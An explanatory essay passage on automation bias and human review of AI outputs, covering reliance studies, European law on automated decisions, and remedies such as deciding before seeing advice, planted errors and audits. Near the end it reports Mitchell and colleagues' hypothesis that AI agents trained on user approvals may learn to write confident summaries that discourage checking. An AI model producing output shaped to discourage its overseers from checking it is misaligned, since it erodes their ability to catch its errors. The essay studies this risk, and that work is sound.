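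Courts have moved beyond small fines. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite invented cases could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation. One filing before it cited 45 cases, 18 of which didn't exist. The client had done the research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The next month a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reasoning that fines and embarrassment were not deterring others.

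Lawyers are unusually well placed to avoid this mistake, since looking up a case usually takes a few minutes and they answer personally for what they file. iStart's *The silent threat of AI complacency* reports six experiments, with more than 1,300 participants, that traced people's failure to check AI output to a lack of accountability for monitoring it. A lack of accountability can't fully explain these filings, because the lawyers were already accountable. Some may have been too busy to check, or may have felt no need because the citations looked normal.

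### Direct answers and later mistakes

The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's study was wrong about half the time from the start, so participants had no chance to get used to a reliable one. The psychologist Nicolas Spatola studied how reliance builds up. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises his finding that people came to rely more on AI when it gave them direct answers than when it supported their own deliberation. This reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance.

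Spatola's summary gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect was. But the result fits the cockpit research on complacency. It also suggests that a short chatbot trial could be misleading, because an office might measure faster work in the first month and miss that the same direct answers were making staff less vigilant.

In other experiments, Spatola found that human expertise influenced people's decisions more than algorithmic expertise did. People can therefore become careless with a chatbot's answers even when they don't give those answers more authority than a person's.

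### Measuring over-reliance on chatbots

Most reliance experiments use a two-step procedure that requires a clear right answer. But a chatbot's reply may be only partly right, or it may address a question with no clear right answer, such as whether to leave a marriage.

Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models identify cases of over-reliance among 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, which collects cases of harm involving AI. A report counted only if all three models gave it that label, and one of the researchers checked the labelling. The number of over-reliance reports rose between 2015 and 2025, but so did the use of AI. These reports made up a sustained share of all reports over the decade, so the rise isn't evidence that individual users have become more careless.

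Researchers have proposed ways to improve experiments on trust in chatbots. Shaw told Dolan that participants should be free to choose whether to use a real chatbot, because showing them a ready-made "AI answer" hides whether they would have asked for one. Researchers should then vary the chatbot's accuracy only on the question they are studying, and record whether people consult it, what they ask and whether they follow the answer. Spatola suggests testing whether users still notice failures after repeated use.

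Another measure is whether people admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that wrong advice made people less willing to admit it, even when they were paid for accuracy. A test that forces everyone to choose an answer would miss this effect. But the AI in the experiment was almost always wrong, so the effect might be smaller with a chatbot that is usually right. The paper also recommends measuring directly whether people verify answers, because someone who relies less on AI may be relying on another source instead.

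### Language models that follow a tool

Language models can also accept another program's mistakes. Liu and Gao asked models whether pieces of computer code contained security flaws. Along with the code, the models received notes from an analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes were false. A false assurance said the code contained a necessary safety check when it didn't, and a false alarm said a check was missing when it was there. In either case, the model could have found the truth by reading the code.

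The study tested eleven model versions from four companies on 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions. False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often raised it, apparently because they led the model to the supposedly missing check.

People could also respond differently to alarms and all-clears, because an alarm shows them where to look and an all-clear gives them a reason to stop looking. British screening readers likewise missed more cancers when the software had failed to flag them.

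Liu and Gao have submitted the paper for publication, but it has not yet passed peer review. If the results hold, they show that a pattern resembling automation bias can occur without tiredness, fear of blame or reverence for computers, though people may not defer for the same reasons as the models. Language models may have picked up human habits from the writing they learn from, and following an analyser that is usually right could also be reasonable.

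Telling the models to be suspicious of the notes didn't reliably help. One model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points when it checked each note against the code in a separate step and was then shown which notes had failed. A second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

### When the chatbot is usually right

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be the best choice when the AI is more accurate than the user. Their results support this more strongly than the word "surrender" suggests. In the first experiment, the chatbot's right answers raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and its wrong ones lowered it by 14. At those rates, using the chatbot would improve people's accuracy if it solved more than about 36% of the puzzles. Without the hidden instructions, a current chatbot would solve nearly all of them.

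Participants also missed many correct answers by not asking the chatbot. When the chatbot had the right answer, they still got 29% of the puzzles wrong, and they gave at least 25 of every 29 of these wrong answers without opening the chat. Doctors working with GPT-4 similarly scored far below the model alone.

This defence of deference concerns how often the chatbot is right, not whether the user can tell when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 everyday questions right, and a user catches and corrects half of its errors without rejecting any right answers, so she ends up with 90 correct answers. A newer chatbot gets 95 right, so she stops checking and ends up with 95. She has gained by trusting it, but by only 5 points, while the chatbot improved by 15. The D3 Institute at Harvard says more generally that the combined performance of people and AI may not rise in step with the AI's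 accuracy.

Now suppose she asks the new chatbot about an unusual clause in her lease, a subject on which it is right only 60% of the time. If she still caught half its errors, she would be right 80% of the time, but without checking she is right only 60% of the time. She has no warning that the chatbot is less reliable here, because it has a good record on everyday questions and its answer about the lease reads just as well.

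Stein's essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, which credits three AI tools alongside its human author, describes two ways users fail to catch bad chatbot answers. Some don't know what a good answer would look like. Others don't notice that anything has gone wrong, so they don't check.

Some evidence suggests that chatbot help doesn't make people better at judging for themselves. Mansoor, in *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds*, describes a four-week study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were real. According to the MIT Media Lab, the chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they used it, but on average they got no better at judging the news without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues,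 2026) reports that people who had used AI help persisted less and did worse when they worked without it.

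## Laws that require human review, and what makes review work

When a bank or government office uses a computer to make a decision about someone, European law often gives them the right to have a person check the result. Many countries have passed similar laws, usually without citing evidence that human reviewers can do this job.

### The European rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. If the organisation relies on a contract or agreement, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest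 the decision.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, because the bank can claim that a person decided if an employee looks at each refusal for five seconds and clicks "confirm". European regulators say that a token gesture doesn't count. But Green (2021) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that any nominal human involvement satisfies the letter of such laws.

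The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that only lenders made decisions. The lender couldn't explain the score because SCHUFA had calculated it.

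The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the law firm TLT, the judges relied on the fact that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". They also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, as another law firm explains in Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

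Under the ruling, whether a decision is automated depends on the effect of the score, not on who signs the letter. By that test, the Dutch tax service's suspensions of childcare benefit look like automated decisions, because payments stopped before a caseworker had opened the file. But the court set no threshold for when a decision draws "strongly" on a score. The rate at which a lender's decisions agree with the scores is an imperfect measure, because a high rate may mean that the scores are good, and a lender could lower it by overriding a few sound scores for show.

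The United Kingdom has instead loosened its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The strict limits now cover only decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Organisations may automate other significant decisions more freely if they tell the person affected, let that person comment, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. The new text defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which addresses a reviewer's five-second click more directly than the old wording did.

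The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, even when a person makes the final decision. The current text of *Article 14* (European Commission) requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to enable human overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware that they may trust the output too readily, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

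Making overseers aware of automation bias is a modest goal. After a lesson on it, Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events that the aid hadn't announced. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a software company can't control whether a benefits office gives its staff only ninety seconds to review each file. But a separate article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

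Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police and border control if they consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply when a false match could lead to an arrest. Even when it does apply, both reviewers may make the same mistake, because they compare the same photographs and the software picks out look-alikes.

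None of these high-risk duties apply yet. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The start date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL.

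### Green's objection

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that staff must keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input. He concludes that they all assume staff can spot an algorithm's errors, a skill that people mostly lack. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

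Green also argues that review makes faulty systems look safe enough to adopt, and that officials who think a tool needs frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. His main example is the *Loomis* case, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to see a risk score as long as it didn't determine the sentence. Green replies that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that it can improve sentencing only by changing some. But a score could change a sentence without determining it on its own, by tipping a judge between two sentences that other reasons support equally.

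Green's claim about skill is too sweeping. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, reviewers did far better than they would have by accepting all of the AI's output. Green himself cites a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a risk tool's errors. Whether a reviewer helps depends on both her skill and how often the system is wrong, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

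His evidence that review legitimises bad systems comes largely from how agencies defend them. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that sorts job seekers, but answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion". This shows that agencies use the reviewer as a defence, but not that they would have dropped the tool without a reviewer. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, went ahead even though officers often didn't examine the claimant's earnings.

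### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company. Investigators said Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why people become inattentive when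 they monitor a machine that rarely needs them.

Green describes a similar reaction to the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. The technology companies blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Green thinks the chief and the companies bear more responsibility because they chose to use a technology with known flaws. But the detectives had ignored a written warning that the match was only a lead, so they are still partly responsible.

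A fairer way to assign blame is to ask whether the person had the time, information and authority to catch the mistake. The New York lawyers who filed cases invented by ChatGPT could have looked them up in minutes, but the Dutch caseworkers had no way to learn why the model had picked a family. A law that makes an employee responsible for reviewing an output should also require the employer to provide the time, information and authority to do so.

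### The case for review

Human review can be worth having even if it doesn't improve average accuracy. Developers can't foresee every situation, and a reviewer can notice an unusual fact that the system doesn't take into account, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. Green accepts that some decisions need human judgement because they involve conflicting aims that nobody can rank in advance. For example, a housing officer may have to choose between the family that has waited longest and one whose flat is damp.

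An appeal has a further advantage over routine checking, because the person affected can bring evidence that the computer never had. Errors also make up a larger share of appealed decisions than of all decisions. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 applications, 50 of them wrongly, and a reviewer catches 40% of errors but wrongly overturns 5% of correct decisions. If she checked every refusal, she would correct 20 errors but wrongly overturn about 47 correct decisions. If only 40 people appealed, half of whom had been wrongly refused, she would correct eight errors and wrongly overturn one correct decision.

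The drawback is that 30 of the 50 wrongly refused people never appealed. Green notes that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for review, and that the review may come after the harm is done. This weakness matters more under Britain's new rules, which depend more on people contesting decisions afterwards.

Some people would object to a machine's judgement however accurate it was, as Weizenbaum did. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. A reviewer who listens to an applicant and can change the result shows her some respect, but a clerk who confirms a refusal without reading the file doesn't. This argument therefore supports human review only when the reviewer has real power.

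### Deciding before seeing the advice

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that the most promising remedy is to get people to engage with the decision themselves. One way is to make them answer before they see the advice.

In an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in meals with help from an AI. Some had to decide before seeing its advice, some had to wait for the advice and some had to ask for it. Others simply saw the advice with an explanation or a statement of how certain the AI was. People in the first three groups accepted wrong advice less often and did about as well as the others when the AI was right, but they liked these designs less.

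Ujué Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments, with 80 and 160 people, to test whether it matters if people see an AI's assessment of a defendant's guilt before or after forming their own view. Those who saw a wrong AI assessment first were more likely to agree with it.

However, deciding first can lead people to reject good advice. In a study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, Federico Cabitza and colleagues found that doctors were more accurate overall when they saw the AI's answer first, even though its wrong answers also persuaded them more. Some who decided first clung to their own judgement. The dermatology doctors who used CORA had the same problem, and missed more correct answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Deciding first therefore makes most sense when the system is often wrong or its errors are especially harmful.

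Romeo and Conti also discuss three studies that found no automation bias, including one with 124 police officers. Participants tended to accept advice that matched what they already thought. If that is common, writing down an answer before seeing the advice may only strengthen a prejudice.

The effort each choice takes also matters. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override. That may discourage good overrides as well as bad ones, as the extra work did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. An office that wants staff to catch more errors could also ask them to justify a random sample of the automated decisions they accept.

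### Explanations

Many policies assume that a reviewer who knows why a system gave an output can judge that output better. The studies in Romeo and Conti's review give little support for this assumption as a general rule.

| Participants and task | What happened |
|---|---|
| 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants | When the AI was wrong, simple explanations misled them more than detailed ones |
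| 92 radiologists reading mammograms | Highlighted areas helped when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, with no significant difference between groups overall |
| 41 people checking chemotherapy prescriptions | Four kinds of explanation did not significantly improve their ability to spot wrong advice |
| 1,403 people selecting staff | Complex explanations added to the mental effort and were hard to use |
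| 731 people solving mazes | Explanations could reduce over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation easy to use |

Green cites an experiment in which explanations increased trust even though they were unrelated to how the algorithm worked. People can take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of quality, as they may with a chatbot's citations.

The maze result suggests that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. A Dutch caseworker who knew that citizenship had raised a family's score would have had one specific thing to check. A paragraph on why the family seemed risky might only have made the score more convincing.

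### Alerts, training and planted errors

A system can also flag which decisions need attention without recommending what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues at INSEAD and the University of Pennsylvania tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 titled masters. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it only alerted them to those moments, and in the rest they had no help.

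Players did better when they were shown the best move or given a warning than when they had no help. Those who saw the best move did better on that move, but then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. The warnings improved the immediate move less but led to stronger play afterwards. For expert players, the warnings gave over 70% of the benefit of being shown the move, while weaker players gained less from them.

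Poulidis and colleagues attribute the later mistakes to reduced effort and a disrupted train of thought. But a player who copies a move may also reach a position she doesn't understand, and trying harder wouldn't fully solve that problem. The AI's advice was highly accurate, so the experiment shows a drawback of relying on good advice. It doesn't show how people handle bad advice, or what happens when the AI fails to flag a critical moment, which is when screening readers and cockpit students did badly.

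Training in the subject seems to help people reject wrong advice. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, 40 university students assessed loans, and those given relevant financial knowledge relied less on the AI's wrong predictions. Among 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds, those trained in wound care were less likely to accept false advice, though they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Feedback intended to adjust people's trust did not help in a 2025 experiment with 160 students.

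Institutions can also test whether reviewers are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting known errors in a system's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Airport security already does something similar with software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of bags.

Planted errors may also make real ones easier to catch, because people often miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An office would have to remove any planted error before it affected a real claimant.

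A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of an individual reviewer's catch rate. If she catches 14 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If she catches 70 out of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 79%. The office should also measure how often she rejects correct outputs, since a reviewer who expects planted errors may start to see errors where there are none. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring how staff check outputs is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance.

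### Do AI agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues focus mainly on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files or making purchases, without a person directing each step. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent repeatedly asks its user for permission and produces more text than she can read, so she starts approving requests without much thought. She also gets less practice at the work she is supposed to judge.

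They add that the damage could reinforce itself. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage checking. This is plausible, but they present it only as a possibility. Their evidence includes research showing that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, which is related but doesn't establish the whole cycle.

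The evidence that people check agents badly is stronger than the evidence that overseeing agents makes them worse at checking. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed automated tests. These programmers were taking shortcuts, but they may have done so from the start. The paper also cites brain recordings showing weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But weaker connectivity during an assisted task doesn't mean a lasting loss of ability, and writing an essay is a different task from overseeing an agent.

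The Polish colonoscopy study comes closer because it measured the same doctors' unaided work before and after they began using AI, but it had no comparison group. Researchers could test the claim about agents by randomly assigning programmers either to supervise agents or to write code themselves for several months, then giving everyone the same faulty code to inspect. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on how such abilities decline in different workplaces.

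Mitchell and colleagues see reason to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. This matters because some actions can't be undone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency stops and reversals may fail when agents act at superhuman speed. It adds that close supervision is expensive and removes much of the reason for using an agent.

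Some of the proposed remedies make sense whether or not overseeing agents damages skills. Regular breaks, separate audits and a second reviewer don't depend on a person noticing that she is tired. Limiting what an agent may do without permission would also leave fewer requests to approve, so a user could give each one more attention.

### Alternatives to reviewing every case

Green wants governments to evaluate a system before they rely on someone to check its outputs. An agency would have to publish evidence that an algorithm suits the decision and that staff using it decide better than they would alone. It would test this first with lay people and then with its own staff. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, has to approve surveillance technology before city departments use it.

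The Swedish breast-screening trial was valuable because it tested people and software together and measured the results for patients. The Epic Sepsis Model shows the danger of skipping that step. But most public offices can't run a trial with almost 106,000 women, and laboratory tests may not predict what staff will do after a year. Kentucky's judges drifted back towards their old habits, so an agency also has to keep measuring after the launch.

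Audits estimate the error rate by thoroughly investigating a random sample of decisions. If an auditor examines 400 decisions and finds 20 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 8%. Unlike appeals, audits include people who never complained. If Australian officials had obtained full pay records for even 100 randomly chosen Robodebt cases, they would probably have seen that income averaging didn't work. But an audit corrects only the cases it examines unless the agency fixes the system, and Robodebt continued despite repeated warnings.

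Requiring the institution to prove that its output was correct would have protected those claimants more directly. The department would have needed evidence of what each person earned in each fortnight before demanding money. The Post Office would have had to show that cash was missing, instead of relying on the presumption that its computer worked. Such a duty would help only if a general statement that the system was working did not count as proof.

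This remedy suits claims about the past, such as a debt or a shortfall. Nobody can prove that a defendant will miss his hearing, so a court can only ask how often the tool's predictions are right for people like him. Proof also costs money, and Robodebt's savings depended on avoiding that cost, but a scheme that can't afford to prove debts shouldn't collect them.

The remaining option is not to automate. Green would ban some uses outright, including police face recognition, because he thinks they would be unjust even if accurate. He would leave any other decision entirely to people when it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, and mainly to the algorithm when it needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests. In cases between these, he would have people keep deciding unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

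That is a sensible starting point, but banning automation doesn't make human decisions fair. A ban on the Dutch risk model would have left in place the CAF fraud team, whose choice of families was even more lopsided.
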